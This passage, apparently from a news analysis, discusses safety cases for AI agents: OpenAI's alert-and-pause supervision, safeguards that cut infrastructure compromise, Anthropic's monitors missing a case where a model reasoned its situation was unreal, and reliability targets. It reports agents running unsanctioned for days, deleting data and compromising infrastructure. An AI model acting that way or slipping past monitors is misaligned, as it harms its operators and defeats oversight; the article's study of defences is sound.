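Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has promised closer supervision of its agents. CyberScoop reports that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. These measures could have cut short the UK institute's three days of unsanctioned activity, but they would come too late to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

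OpenAI also found that models were in some cases more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. A 100-fold reduction would turn 1,000 serious errors in a million runs into ten. But the Medicare agent was an internal one without these safeguards, so the benefit depends on developers using them internally too.

A safety case is weak if it relies on what the agent reports about itself. In July Anthropic took its models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation as a sign that they believed it. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When it tested its monitoring tools on the incidents, those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they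 happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Testing alone can't supply the proof either. The Princeton group thinks some unsupervised work will need 99.999% reliability. By the rule of three, showing that would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or 30 years of the shop's refund requests. Aviation has an even stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers meet it partly by building in backups that fail independently, which copies of one model can't do.

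A convincing safety case for an agent would therefore have to rest largely on limits outside the model, such as spending caps, restricted access and tested backups. Rabanser and colleagues add that firms should set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment, and should report and analyse incidents as airlines do. Australia is considering a law on mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome one.
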